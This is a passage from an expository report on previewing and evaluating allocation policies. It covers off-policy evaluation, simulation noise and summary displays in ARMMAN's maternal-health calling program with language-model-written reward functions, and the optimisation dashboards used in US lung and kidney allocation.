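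*Off-policy evaluation* estimates outcomes from past records without simulating anybody. It relies on the fact that some people in the records happened to get the treatment that the new policy would have given them. The estimate counts those people more heavily and the rest less. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the basic version, which in plainer notation is

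estimate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (wᵢ × Gᵢ)

wᵢ = product over all weeks of [π_new(a | s) ÷ π_old(a | s)]

Here n is the number of records and Gᵢ is the total reward in record i. For each week, a is the action the old policy took in state s, and π_old(a | s) and π_new(a | s) are the probabilities that the old and new policies would take that action in that state.

In the example of the 1,000 mothers, if the program chose its last 100 calls at random, it called about 40 low-income mothers, of whom 16 engaged, and did not call the other 360, of whom 108 engaged. The new policy would call 100 of these 400 mothers, which raises their probability of a call from 0.1 to 0.25. Each mother who was called therefore has a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.1 = 2.5, and each of the rest has a weight of 0.75 ÷ 0.9 = 0.833. The estimate for the group is 16 × 2.5 + 108 × 0.833 = 130, which matches the table. The new policy never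 calls the other 600 mothers, so the 60 of them who got a call have a weight of 0. Of the remaining 540, 270 engaged, and each has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11, which gives 300. The method gives the right answer without requiring an estimate of a call's effect.

It could do so because the old calls were random. If the program had been following its default policy, it would have called no low-income mothers, and the weight for a called one would be 0.25 divided by zero. Off-policy evaluation needs *overlap*, which means the old policy must have had some chance of doing whatever the new one would do. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, explains that this requirement cannot be dropped. If the old policy never took an action, its data cannot be used to work out what that action would have earned.

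This is awkward for a program that already uses an index policy, which calls only the top-ranked women. In 2021, the bandit's first calls went to four clusters, compared with 20 in the round-robin group. The longer a program follows one objective, the more it learns about the women that objective favours, but a new directive will often favour other women.

Long forecasts cause a second difficulty. Suppose that calls had gone to a random 10 per cent of mothers each week, and that a new policy would call a mother in weeks 1, 5 and 9 only. Out of 2,100 mothers, about one would have exactly that record, and she would count for some 2,600. The whole estimate would depend on whether she happened to listen. Jiang and Xie show that the error is bounded by a quantity proportional to

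√(C^H ÷ n)

where C is the largest weekly ratio of new to old probabilities and H is the number of weeks. With the ratio of 2.5 from the example and 12 weeks, C^H is about 60,000. This is a worst case, and there are refinements that do better, but the basic method suits single decisions or policies that differ only slightly from the old one.

Simulation avoids this problem because it works even if no one in the records followed the whole sequence. If the model is right, every mother passes through the same two states, and a record of any week helps to estimate what happens in any other week.

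In *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) used both methods on ARMMAN's records. Their off-policy estimate weights each week's reward only by the choices made up to that week, and divides by the average weight to limit extreme values. They split women from the round-robin group of the 2021 trial into groups of 639, with 18 calls a week for seven weeks. Compared with making no calls, the 126 calls would have led to about 50 more messages heard under decision-focused learning, and about 15 more under either the two-stage method or random choice. Decision-focused learning also did better in a simulation built from the records.

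Wang and colleagues note that the weighted estimate varies more than the simulation, but the simulation needs assumptions wherever the records are incomplete. The two agree, which is encouraging, though both use the same small number of calls. Those calls were also made according to enrolment date rather than at random. Treating them as random assumes that enrolment date is unrelated to how a woman responds, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

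### Noise from one run to the next

Two simulations of the same policy give different results because each mother's next state is drawn at random. In the worked example, the number of engaged low-income mothers has a standard deviation of about 9 across runs of the same policy. The difference between one run of the old policy and one of the new has a standard deviation of about 13, while the true gain is only 10 mothers. A preview based on one run of each policy would therefore wrongly show fewer engaged low-income mothers under the new policy more than a fifth of the time.

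Averaging several runs of each policy reduces this random variation with fairly little computation. With 10 runs of each policy, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 4, and the preview would show the wrong direction of change less than 1 per cent of the time. With 100 runs, the standard deviation falls to 1.3. A program can also use the same random numbers for both policies, so that women whom both policies treat the same way behave the same way in both simulations, and their results cancel out in the subtraction.

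The number of runs needed depends on the size of the change. PRIORITY2REWARD uses 10, as did Valapour and colleagues when they compared six scoring rules for donor lungs. *The ETKidney simulator* uses 200, and reports the average and the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of results. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* compared the existing US liver rules with a composite allocation score, over three simulated years and 50 runs. Deaths averaged 7,771 under the existing rules and 7,679 under the score, with standard deviations of about 46 and 41. A single pair of runs would have shown more deaths under the score about one time in 15. With 50 runs, there is practically no doubt that the simulated average is lower under the score.

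Jain and colleagues averaged 60 runs, but some of the changes they forecast are very small. For a directive that moved at most 30 calls a week to high-risk mothers, they report 18 per cent more calls to that group and 0.3 per cent more listening. If about 40 per cent of the 597 high-risk mothers listen in a given week, 0.3 per cent is about seven extra engaged weeks out of 2,400. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference of about that size between two averages of 60 runs, unless both sets of runs used the same random numbers. The gain in listening may therefore be due to chance, although the shift in calls is real within the simulation.

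### Errors in the inputs

The liver comparison has a p-value below 0.001, but that figure reflects only the randomness of the draws, and running the simulation more times could make it smaller. Extra runs show more precisely what would happen if the inputs were correct, but they don't fix a wrong probability or a mistake in the simulation itself, such as the one that affected US lung allocation.

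In the worked example, the crucial input is the 10 percentage points that a call adds to engagement among low-income mothers. Suppose the program had estimated this from 50 past calls, after which 20 of the mothers engaged. The standard error of that 40 per cent is about 7 percentage points, so the forecast gain of 10 mothers over 100 calls is uncertain by about 7 in either direction. This uncertainty is larger than the noise left after 10 runs and five times the noise left after 100. More runs reduce the noise, but only more calls to low-income mothers would reduce the error in the input.

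A wrong input can also change which policy the preview simulates. If the estimate had been one standard error higher, at 17 points, low-income mothers would overtake the others at a weight of about 1.2, and a weight of 1.5 would move every call instead of none. At 3 points, they would need a weight of almost 7. The manager's chart would not show this uncertainty.

Calls are rare in the real program too. Verma, Verma and colleagues (2023) report in *Decision-Focused Evaluation* that more than 80 per cent of the mothers in ARMMAN's field studies received none. There was usually enough data to estimate how a woman behaved without a call, but not how she would behave after one. The researchers therefore pooled the calls within clusters of similar women, as Mate and colleagues had done. Mate and colleagues had data on 4,238 past participants, but a few of their clusters still had no usable data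 on calls, so they filled in those values by a rule of thumb. Pooling assumes that women who listen alike without a call also respond alike to one, so a preview built this way cannot show whether poorer women in a cluster respond less than better-off ones.

*Decision-Focused Evaluation* compared the predicted probabilities with what women later did in three studies. The average error was 0.33 in April 2021, 0.40 in January 2022 and 0.30 in May 2022, which is very large for a quantity between 0 and 1. Part of this error arises because a few weeks of records give only a rough estimate of any one woman's true probabilities.

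The researchers then took the 200 women with the highest predicted indices and measured how far each was from her place in a ranking based on observed behaviour, as a share of the whole population. This error averaged 0.495 in January 2022 and 0.486 in May 2022, little better than the 0.497 and 0.493 expected from choosing women at random. The system clearly beat chance only in April 2021, with 0.436 against 0.495, and that was also the only time the calls prevented a significant number of engagement drops.

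The May 2022 study had the most accurate probabilities of the three but still did worse than the April 2021 study. Good average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a preview is reliable, because the errors that matter are those that change who is at the top of the list. The January study appears to be the source of PRIORITY2REWARD's data. The dashboard estimates probabilities from the women's own listening records, so the ranking error does not directly apply to it. But newly enrolled women have no such records, so a preview for them would need the kind of predictions that did so poorly.

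Preview forecasts also tend to be too optimistic, because the program uses the same estimates to choose women and to simulate how they respond. Ranking women by estimated benefit favors those whose benefit is overestimated. Suppose a call would raise engagement by 15 percentage points in each of two clusters, but the estimates are 10 for one and 20 for the other. The policy calls the second cluster, and the preview predicts 20 extra engaged women per 100 calls when the true number is 15. The forecasts for the old and new policies both have this bias, so subtracting one from the other removes some of it, but how much depends on which women each policy selects.

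In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues considered the estimated call effects too noisy and replaced them with synthetic ones. They kept the real data on how women behave without calls, and drew the effect of a call from a normal distribution whose mean was a weighted sum of the woman's age, income and education. They made three versions with different weights. If the features are in the order in which the paper lists them, the weight on income is negative in all three, so calls help poorer women more by construction. This is a reasonable way to test whether one method of choosing rewards beats another, but it doesn't show what would happen to listening in Mumbai if ARMMAN favoured poorer women, because the researchers chose how the effect of a call depends on income.

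The direct remedy is to make some calls at random. Jiang and Xie note that online services that choose content for each user often add a small amount of randomness so that their records remain useful for evaluating other policies. A program with 210 calls a week could set aside 10 of them, which would give it about 500 random calls in a year. Every kind of woman would then have some chance of a call, and the program could measure the effect of calls on women who are not selected under the current objective. The drawback is that those 10 calls would, on average, do less good in the week they were made.

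## What summary statistics show and what they hide

A PRIORITY2REWARD forecast covers 2,100 mothers for 12 weeks, so one simulated run of a policy produces 25,200 records of whether a mother got a call and whether she listened. A manager cannot read all of these and compare them with another 25,200 from the default policy, so a preview has to summarize them. The choice of summary determines which losses the manager can see.

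### The main displays

Most previews add up the records by group. The table defines four common displays for a group g and gives their values for low-income mothers in the earlier example, where all 100 calls move to them from other mothers.

| Display | Definition | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls by group | calls to mothers in g | 0 | 100 |
| Good outcomes by group | engaged weeks of mothers in g | 120 | 130 |
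| Share of good outcomes | engaged weeks in g ÷ engaged weeks of all mothers | 27.3% | 30.2% |
| Total | engaged weeks of all mothers | 440 | 430 |

The DLM uses the third display, which shows a language model that the low-income share of listeners rose by three percentage points. Because the display gives a share rather than a total, it doesn't show that ten fewer mothers are listening. It also doesn't show that low-income mothers went from receiving none of the calls to receiving all of them.

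A rising share is weak evidence that the group has gained, because the share also rises when other groups lose. If the program cancelled all its calls, the same 120 low-income mothers would engage, but the number of other mothers who engage would fall from 320 to 300, raising the low-income share to 28.6 per cent. Nearly half of the increase in the table therefore comes from other mothers losing their calls.

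A group's share can fall even when its count rises. *Balancing Act*, by Verma and colleagues, gives the counts for two candidate formulas for the directive "Focus on those with high education". The first formula ignores whether women listen, so no call can improve its score. After discounting, postgraduates had about 61 of 862 engaged weeks under the first formula and about 66 of 959 under the second. Their share fell from 7.1 to 6.9 per cent because the total grew faster than their count. A manager who saw only the shares could conclude that the better formula had harmed postgraduates.

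The DLM's display gives 36 percentages for each candidate formula but none for the default policy, so there is no baseline for comparison. In one logged run, the directive was to slightly favour middle-aged women who speak Marathi. The first candidate formula gave the favoured women 36 times the weight of everyone else, and women aged 31 to 40 had 82.79 per cent of the engaged weeks. The rival formula gave the favoured women only twice the weight, but the share was still 81.90 per cent. Most of the 82.79 per cent therefore probably reflects who happened to be in the small sample rather than a strong preference in the formula.

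PRIORITY2REWARD does better on this point because it shows calls and engagement by group beside those under the default policy. However, Verma and colleagues describe no panel for total engagement. A reader could add up the engagement bars under each policy if they show counts, but could not get the total from percentages alone.

The VORTEX system shows coverage of the favoured group alongside total utility, so readers can see the trade-off between them. In a sample comparison by Xiong and Tambe, coverage of the favoured group rises from 22.0 to 27.5 per cent, while total utility falls from 82.4 to 80.7, a drop of about 2 per cent.

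### What a breakdown by one trait misses

Suppose a manager asks a program to prioritise low-income women and older women, meaning women who are either, but the formula rewards only women who are both. The program has 40 calls to allocate among 400 women, of whom 100 are both low-income and older, 100 are only low-income, 100 are only older, and 100 are neither.

| Calls to | Default policy | New policy |
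|---|---|---|
| Low-income older women | 10 | 40 |
| Low-income younger women | 10 | 0 |
| Better-off older women | 10 | 0 |
| Better-off younger women | 10 | 0 |
| **All low-income women** | 20 | 40 |
| **All older women** | 20 | 40 |

Of the 300 women the manager wanted to help, 200 have lost any chance of a call, but a preview that breaks down calls by one trait at a time doesn't show this. It shows only the last two rows, which look like a complete success. If the correct formula spread the 40 calls evenly over all 300 women, each chart would show about 27 calls instead of 40, so the correct formula would look worse and a manager choosing by the charts would reject it.

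Single-trait charts can also stay the same while the allocation changes. If 20 calls went to low-income older women and 20 to better-off younger women, the income and age charts would both look as they did under the default. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) describes how an algorithm that classifies people can treat two groups equally on each trait alone and still treat people with a combination of traits, such as black women, as badly as possible.

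The logged DLM run for middle-aged Marathi speakers has the same gap. Under the first candidate formula, women aged 31 to 50 had 84 per cent of the engaged weeks and Marathi speakers had 83 per cent, so the share for women in both groups could be anywhere from 67 to 83 per cent. Under the other formula, the range is 65 to 82 per cent. The language model therefore chose between the two formulas without the figure for women in both groups, which was the subject of the directive.

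Real data contain differences of this kind. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examined predictions of which hospital patients would die. The false alarm rate for patients in the "Other" ethnicity category was 28.2 per cent, but it ranged from 21.1 to 37.1 per cent across four fairly large subgroups defined also by gender and insurance. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), which studied government data, found remarkably little bias against people in its "Africa" category when it measured a single trait. When the researchers combined traits, the same people had the highest average error of any subgroup. Both studies concern prediction errors, but counts of calls can hide differences in the same way. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026), which deals with allocation directly, notes that people whom a service puts in one priority category, such as a risk level,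 may differ greatly in race, gender and income.

There are too many combinations of traits to remedy this by showing them all. The DLM's 36 categories come from seven traits. Taking the traits two at a time gives 544 combinations, and taking all seven together gives 60,480, about eight for every mother in the ARMMAN study that supplied the data. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) notes that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of traits, and that group comparisons lose statistical power as this happens.

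No breakdown can use a trait that the program does not record. Behari and colleagues report that ARMMAN does not collect caste or religion. It has good reasons not to hold such data on poor women. But if a new formula moved calls away from one religious community, no chart could show it directly. The researchers also left out pregnancy history to concentrate on social and economic traits. A preview built on the same features would not show whether women with earlier complications were getting fewer calls.

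Group totals also hide which individuals gain and lose. If the default policy calls 30 low-income women and the new one calls 50, but only 10 women are on both lists, the chart shows a gain of 20 calls for the group even though 20 women have lost theirs. This could happen if the new formula reorders women within the group, for example by adding a bonus for those with little schooling.

*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) compared ways of choosing whom to help in health data and found that policies of similar overall value can select different people. It recommends reading a policy's value together with the overlap between allocations and a profile of the people selected. A program can measure the overlap by counting how many women appear on both allocation lists, which takes very little computation because the simulation already has them.

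### Scoring each part of a directive

*Balancing Act*, by Verma and colleagues, presents the *Social Choice Language Model* (SCLM), which leaves both the manager and the language model with less to read. A language model still writes the candidate formulas, 20 for each directive in the experiments, but an ordinary program then selects one by a rule the user has chosen.

The program first splits the directive into clauses, such as "prioritise low-income women" and "prioritise older women". It asks the DLM for a reward function for each clause alone. It then simulates every candidate policy and scores it on each clause i:

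sᵢ = (reward on clause i under the candidate − reward under the default) ÷ reward under the default

A score of 0.1 means the candidate does 10 per cent better than the default on that clause. In a version that needs less computation, a language model rates each candidate from 1 to 5 based on the group breakdown.

The user chooses a *welfare function*, which combines the clause scores into one number. The system returns the candidate with the highest value. There are three options:

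- Sum (utilitarian): s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ
- Product (Nash): s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ
- Minimum (egalitarian): the smallest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

They can give different answers. In this invented case, each one picks a different candidate:

| Candidate | Low-income clause | Older clause | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | **0.32** | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 | **0.020** | 0.12 |
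| C | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.017 | **0.13** |

The sum can be high even if older women gain almost nothing, as long as low-income women gain enough. The minimum depends only on the clause that scores worse. The product falls between these two, but Verma and colleagues define it only for positive scores, and a score relative to the default is negative whenever a group loses. Multiplying two negative scores would make two losses look like a gain, so a program would have to rescale the scores first.

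The scores can also be wrong. The paper proves that if every score is within a factor α of its true value, the chosen candidate's welfare is at most 1 − α² below the best available, or 19 per cent when α = 0.9.

Verma and colleagues tested the system on 12 directives that each favour two groups, using ARMMAN's records and synthetic call effects. They measured the percentage change in engaged weeks for each favoured group and added the two. With this sum as its welfare function, the SCLM raised the total by 21.5 points, compared with 6.2 for the DLM. The favoured group that did worse gained 2.2 per cent on average under the SCLM but lost 5.3 per cent under the DLM.

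Choosing the minimum instead should have helped the group that did worse, but that group gained only 2.1 per cent, and the combined gain fell to 11.5 points. The likely reason is that the system and the test defined the two groups slightly differently. The system scored each clause with a formula written by a language model, while the researchers judged the results by the most extreme category alone, such as the lowest income bracket.

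The measured effect depends heavily on where a category ends. When the researchers counted the two most extreme categories of each trait instead of one, the combined gain under the sum fell from 21.5 to 10.6 points. With three categories, it became a loss of 3.4 points. Women in the lowest income bracket were listening more, but many of those just above them were listening less. A manager who wrote "low income" might well have meant all three brackets, and a single bar labelled "low income" would look like a success or a failure depending on how many brackets it included.

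Few health workers will have a view on whether to maximise a sum or a product. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) suggest showing them a few finished policies instead. Their method covers a family of welfare functions, from the minimum to the sum, and looks for a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for each function. In the ARMMAN setting, a single policy reached at least 92 per cent of the best possible value on every function they checked, and with two policies to choose from, the figure rose to 98 per cent. A manager would compare bar charts of how each policy affects women by age and education. In the paper's example, three policies affect these groups quite differently, so a high welfare score doesn't show who gains.

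### Penalising unintended shifts

As Verma and colleagues note, unintended shifts arise because traits are correlated. Favouring women with low incomes somewhat reduced engagement among highly educated women, because moving calls between income groups also moves them between education groups.

Suppose that, in the example of the 1,000 mothers, 40 per cent of the better-off mothers are graduates but only 10 per cent of the low-income mothers are. If the program picks at random within each group, moving all 100 calls to low-income mothers takes about 40 calls from graduates and gives about 10 to other graduates. An income chart would not show this change, so the manager would have to think to open an education chart to see it.

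The SCLM lets the user add a clause asking it not to shift the distribution of outcomes for a trait that the directive leaves out. It scores this clause with the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another if one imagines them as piles of earth. For ordered categories one step apart, the usual formula is

distance = Σ |F_new(k) − F_old(k)|

where F(k) is the share of good outcomes that belong to women in category k or below. Imagine three levels of schooling with shares of 30, 40 and 30 per cent under the default, and 32, 43 and 25 per cent under the new policy. The cumulative shares go from 30 and 70 per cent to 32 and 75 per cent, so the distance is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07.

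Verma and colleagues tested these clauses on 18 directives, six favouring one group and 12 favouring two. The gain in the table is the sum of the percentage changes for the favoured groups.

| Method | Gain for favoured groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| DLM | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| DLM, asked in words to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| SCLM | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| SCLM with clauses against shifts | 15.4% | 0.099 |

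Asking the language model to avoid side effects barely reduced them and wiped out the benefit to the favoured groups. Computing the side effects and including them in the selection reduced them by more than two-thirds. The SCLM without the extra clauses caused about as much unintended shift as the DLM, so a better selection rule doesn't prevent side effects unless they are one of its criteria.

The rise in the gain from 13.1 to 15.4 per cent is odd, since adding an aim normally worsens results on the others. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the difference may be chance. The penalty may also have removed formulas that relied on the wrong traits. The fall in the shift is far too large to be chance, but part of it is built in, because the researchers judged the system by the same distance it used to choose. The result shows that some of the 20 candidates had small side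 effects and helped the favoured groups no less.

A penalty on shifts can work against the manager's purpose. Women with low incomes tend to have less schooling, and both count as disadvantages in ARMMAN's risk score, so a manager who favours low-income women may be glad to see more calls go to women with little schooling. The penalty discourages this shift. The easiest way to favour low-income women without changing how calls are distributed by education is to call low-income graduates, who are probably not the women the manager had in mind.

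In its usual form, the distance also compares shares, so it would be zero if every education group lost a tenth of its engaged weeks. The SCLM therefore has a separate clause for the total. Adding this clause reduced the drop in total engagement below the default from 5.4 to 3.9 per cent, but it also reduced the gain for the favoured groups from 13.1 to 8.9 per cent. A program could reasonably accept either result.

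### The right mix in the wrong places

A policy can perform badly even when its group figures closely match a target. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, show this with simulated hotel prices. Several automated editors tried to repair a pricing rule so that it would behave like an approved benchmark. For each of 12 regions, defined by time, unsold rooms and market, the editors received a summary of how their mix of prices differed from the benchmark's, but not the price the benchmark charged in any particular situation.

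Zhu and Chang measured how far each repaired rule's overall mix of prices was from the benchmark's:

D = Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) and q(a) are the proportions of the time that the two rules charge price a. D is 0 if the mixes are identical and 2 if they have no price in common. The researchers then tested the rules on 5,000 new simulated episodes.

| Rule | Distance from benchmark's price mix | Revenue per available room |
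|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0 | 108.75 |
| Starting rule, unrepaired | 1.153 | 102.75 |
| Language-model editor | 0.266 | 108.47 |
| Tree-search editor | 0.214 | 98.91 |
| Guided search with a larger budget | 0.074 | 99.70 |

Both search methods scored better than the language model on the overall mix of prices, but they earned less than the rule they were supposed to repair. They charged roughly the right prices in the right proportions, but in the wrong situations. When Zhu and Chang compared the mix within each episode instead of across all episodes, the language model scored better than both search methods.

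In another test, the researchers gave the language model summaries attached to the wrong regions. The overall mix was still nearly as close to the benchmark, at 0.294, but revenue fell to 94.30. Some of that fall may be due to less searching, because this test used only 200 queries, against 2,500 in the main run. A reader who looked only at the overall mix would hardly have noticed that the summaries were mismatched.

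A calling program can go wrong in the same way. It could give low-income women the number of calls the manager intended, but make them in weeks when the women were listening anyway, as happened with many of the round-robin calls in the 2021 trial. A chart of calls by group would not show this problem, but adding a chart of engagement should.

The study shows that a summary can improve while the outcome gets worse, and that relying on a single measure is risky even when that measure is accurate. Zhu and Chang recommend a dashboard that shows outcomes and several measures of behaviour at different levels of detail. The study used one simulator and one benchmark, and the editors were programs, so it is not evidence about how well a manager would read a dashboard.

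### More panels, or automatic flags

Each of these problems is a reason to add another panel, showing totals, pairs of traits, overlap between call lists, or different cut-offs for "low income". But showing calls and engagement under two policies for the DLM's 36 categories would already take 144 bars. A manager who has to approve a call list that morning might study none of them properly, and extra panels would then make the preview worse. This concern is reasonable, but experiments are needed to show how well people read such displays.

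One reply is that software can check all the panels and flag the largest changes, so nobody has to read every one. Among the 400 women, a program that compared every pair of traits would find that low-income younger women had gone from ten calls to none, and it could put that at the top of the screen. Checking 544 combinations takes a computer almost no time once the simulation is done.

Some large changes that get flagged are only noise. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a program that tested 544 combinations would flag about 27 of them even if nothing had changed. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) measured this problem in audits of language models' answers about fictional Indian people. In test data with 738 subgroups, from which every effect specific to a combination of traits had been removed, a simple method based on single traits still flagged 66.1 subgroups per dataset, while a carefully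 calibrated test flagged 0.09. On the models' real answers, the calibrated test flagged only about 3 per cent of subgroups, which the study treats as candidates for closer scrutiny and not as proof of harm.

A preview has an advantage over such an audit because a program can rerun the simulation before showing anyone a flag, which filters out losses due to random draws. Rerunning will not remove losses that come from wrong estimates of how women respond to calls, and those estimates are weakest for combinations of traits that few women share.

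Someone also has to decide what counts as a large change. If the software ranks changes by percentage, a group of five women who lose three calls will rank above a group of a thousand who lose forty. If it ranks them by the number of calls, small groups will almost never appear, however badly they do. Listing the top few changes by each measure would be a sensible compromise and would still fit on one screen.

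## Tools that let experts vary the objective themselves

The previews described so far show a manager one proposal to approve or send back. The manager can judge whether it beats the default, but some third objective might beat both. In the example of the 1,000 mothers, a slider that updated the forecast as the weight changed would have shown within seconds that all the calls move once the weight passes 2.

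The most developed tools of roughly this kind come from US organ allocation, where committees had to choose the weights in a new scoring formula and wanted to see many versions before settling on one.

### One score for every candidate

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for organs from deceased donors. Committees of transplant professionals and patients draft the rules, the public comments on the drafts, and a board votes on them. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network.

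The older rules sort candidates into classes and offer each organ to one class at a time. An organ from a child might go first to all children within a fixed distance, then to the most urgent adults within the same distance, and then to children farther away. A candidate just outside the circle can wait behind people inside it who are much less ill. In 2018 the network decided to replace the classes with *continuous distribution*, which ranks everyone by a *composite allocation score*:

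score = w₁ × urgency + w₂ × proximity + w₃ × child + …

A rating scale first converts each attribute to a number between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes the first policy of this type, which took effect for lungs on 9 March 2023. The policy gave 25 per cent of the weight to survival without a transplant, 25 per cent to survival after one, 20 per cent to being a child, 15 per cent to biological traits that make a match hard to find, 10 per cent to being near the donor hospital, and 5 per cent to having once donated an organ.

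In ARMMAN's program, an optimiser turns a reward function into a ranking. In organ allocation, the committee sets the ranking formula directly, and someone then has to simulate its effects. Committees used to request simulations of a few sets of weights, read the report, adjust the weights and ask again. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues report in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* that this could take months or years. The previous overhaul of kidney allocation took a decade and well over 30 simulated options.

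### Working backwards from outcomes to weights

Papalexopoulos and colleagues reversed the order. The committee would say what outcomes it wanted, and an optimiser would look for weights that produced them. In plain notation, the problem is

minimise B_j(x), subject to B_i(x) ≤ b_i for every other outcome i

where x is the set of weights, B_i(x) is the simulator's forecast for outcome i, and b_i is the worst value the committee will accept. The researchers argue that people can debate deaths and distances more sensibly than they can debate whether childhood should count for twice as much as proximity.

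The lung simulator was too slow to run at every step of the search, so the researchers simulated 10,000 random sets of weights, 20 times each, and fitted a simple formula to each outcome. In tests on sets of weights not used for fitting, the formulas explained 96 per cent of the variation on average, but only 85 per cent for the gap in transplant rates between men and women.

They built these formulas into a dashboard for the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the network at the time. In one example, the user asks for the fewest possible deaths, a median distance of at most 200 nautical miles, and no fall in the transplant rate for children under 12. Within seconds the dashboard returns a set of weights and a forecast in which deaths fall from 1,077 to 932. If no weights can meet all the targets, it returns the ones that come closest.

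Repeating the search with different limits on distance produces a curve that shows, for each distance, the lowest number of deaths on the waiting list that any set of weights could achieve. This curve is a *Pareto frontier*, the set of policies that cannot improve on one outcome without doing worse on another. The old lung policy was not on the frontier, so the committee could reduce deaths without increasing distance. Choosing a point on the frontier was harder, because any further reduction in deaths meant longer journeys.

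The analysts identified a weight of 10 per cent for proximity, at which the median distance was about 175 nautical miles. Lower weights sent organs farther but saved few additional lives. SRTR then simulated weights of 10, 15 and 20 per cent on newer data and found the same pattern. The committee chose 10 per cent.

The two groups agreed less closely on the size of the benefit. Papalexopoulos and colleagues forecast 20 per cent fewer deaths on the waiting list, and SRTR forecast 40 per cent. In the first six months, the median distance was 353 nautical miles, twice the figure on the analysts' chart, which used data on patients from 2009 to 2011. Alcorn (2023) reports in *Briefing to the OPTN Board of Directors on Continuous Distribution of Organs* that the rise was consistent with SRTR's simulations.

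### What the kidney committee saw and changed

In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) cut the time needed to simulate one year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, using a new algorithm that runs the same model. They ran 50,000 simulations, which would have taken one computer 34 years at the old speed and takes less than nine days at the new one. They also built a website where committee members could study the results and run the optimiser themselves.

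The committee still asked SRTR for a full simulation of four optimised policies. OPTN's July *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2023) presents the results as answers to questions the committee had asked in advance, such as whether children would keep their good access to transplants. In the simulation, children kept that access, but kidneys for them travelled much farther. The transplant rate fell by a little over half for candidates whose antibodies rule out at least 99.9 per cent of donors.

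According to the OPTN's summary of the October meeting (2023), analysts from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) responded by designing a much steeper rating scale for antibodies, which reserves most of the points for the patients who are hardest to match, and producing four new policies. The optimiser minimised deaths on the waiting list, graft failures in the first year, and gaps in transplant rates between blood types, regions and races. Constraints prevented it from reducing the number of transplants for children, for the hardest-to-match patients or for people with blood type B. The four policies came from different limits on how far kidneys could travel and on how many had to go to the top fifth of candidates by expected survival.

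| | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance, at most (% of current) | 100 | 110 | 110 | 125 |
| Transplants for the best-survival fifth, at least (% of current) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| Weight on proximity | 7.9% | 6.9% | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| Weight on waiting time | 3.9% | 4.1% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Weight on matching long-lasting kidneys to long-lived patients | 5.5% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
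| Weight on one type of tissue match | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

The forecasts for total transplants, deaths and early graft failures were similar under all four. D2 narrowed the regional gaps most, and one member supported it because its only drawback was a median journey about 20 nautical miles longer. Staff replied that longer journeys raise other concerns that nobody could yet measure, because the network did not collect data on transport costs and the simulator did not model how long a kidney would spend without a blood supply. Other members pointed out that flights are limited and asked to see the longest journeys as well as the median.

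The committee was divided about children because a lower weight would shorten the journeys but might mean fewer transplants. The analysts then ran a simulation in which no hospital accepted a kidney for a child from more than 250 nautical miles away. Journeys returned to about their present length, and the number of transplants barely fell. The weight stayed at 10 per cent in all four new policies.

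Members also had trouble with a chart showing that giving more weight to waiting time raised the average waiting time at transplant. One member had expected the opposite. The average covers only people who receive a kidney, so it rises when more kidneys go to those who have waited longest. Another member suggested plotting the percentage of long-waiting patients who get a transplant. A frontier drawn with the original measure would have been correct, but some readers would have mistaken the good end for the bad one.

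By the time of this meeting, the board had told the committee to hold back its proposal and consider how it would affect the number of donated kidneys that go unused. In March 2024 the committee asked SRTR whether simulations could predict that number, according to HRSA. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (2025) describes continuing work with SRTR and MIT on the problem. HRSA then ordered a pause on all new continuous distribution work from 1 July 2025, until the network had dealt with organs being offered out of the official order. According to the OPTN's summary of the committee's July meeting (2025), one member objected that the network could do both at once.

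The project was still on hold in November 2025, according to OPTN (2025) minutes, and HRSA lists the policy proposal as a future step. HRSA expects implementation to take about a year after approval. The United States is therefore almost certainly still allocating kidneys by the older classes in late 2026, and none of the optimised policies has ever been used to allocate one.

### What the public dashboards leave out

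In early 2022, the network invited the public to compare attributes in pairs and say which should matter more, all else being equal. It also released two dashboards, one for kidney transplants and one for pancreas transplants. UNOS's *Interactive visualizations now available as part of policy development* explains that users can adjust individual attributes and see how a sample list of invented candidates changes. For example, raising the weight on childhood can move a child above an adult on the list.

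The dashboards explain the formula well, but they show one list for one organ. They do not forecast how many children would get a kidney in a year, how far the kidneys would travel or who would die waiting. In the committee's charts, the number of transplants for children levelled off at about 1,100 a year as the weight given to childhood rose. Someone using the public dashboard could keep raising the weight and see the child's score rise, with no sign that the number of transplants for children had stopped increasing.

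A related weakness of comparing attributes in pairs is that judging which one matters more doesn't show how much weight each needs. The antibody attribute has a weight of 40 per cent in all four kidney policies, four times the weight on childhood, but this doesn't mean that the committee considers it four times as important. The scale is so steep that most candidates get very few of those points, and the weight has to be large to help the small number of people who are almost impossible to match.

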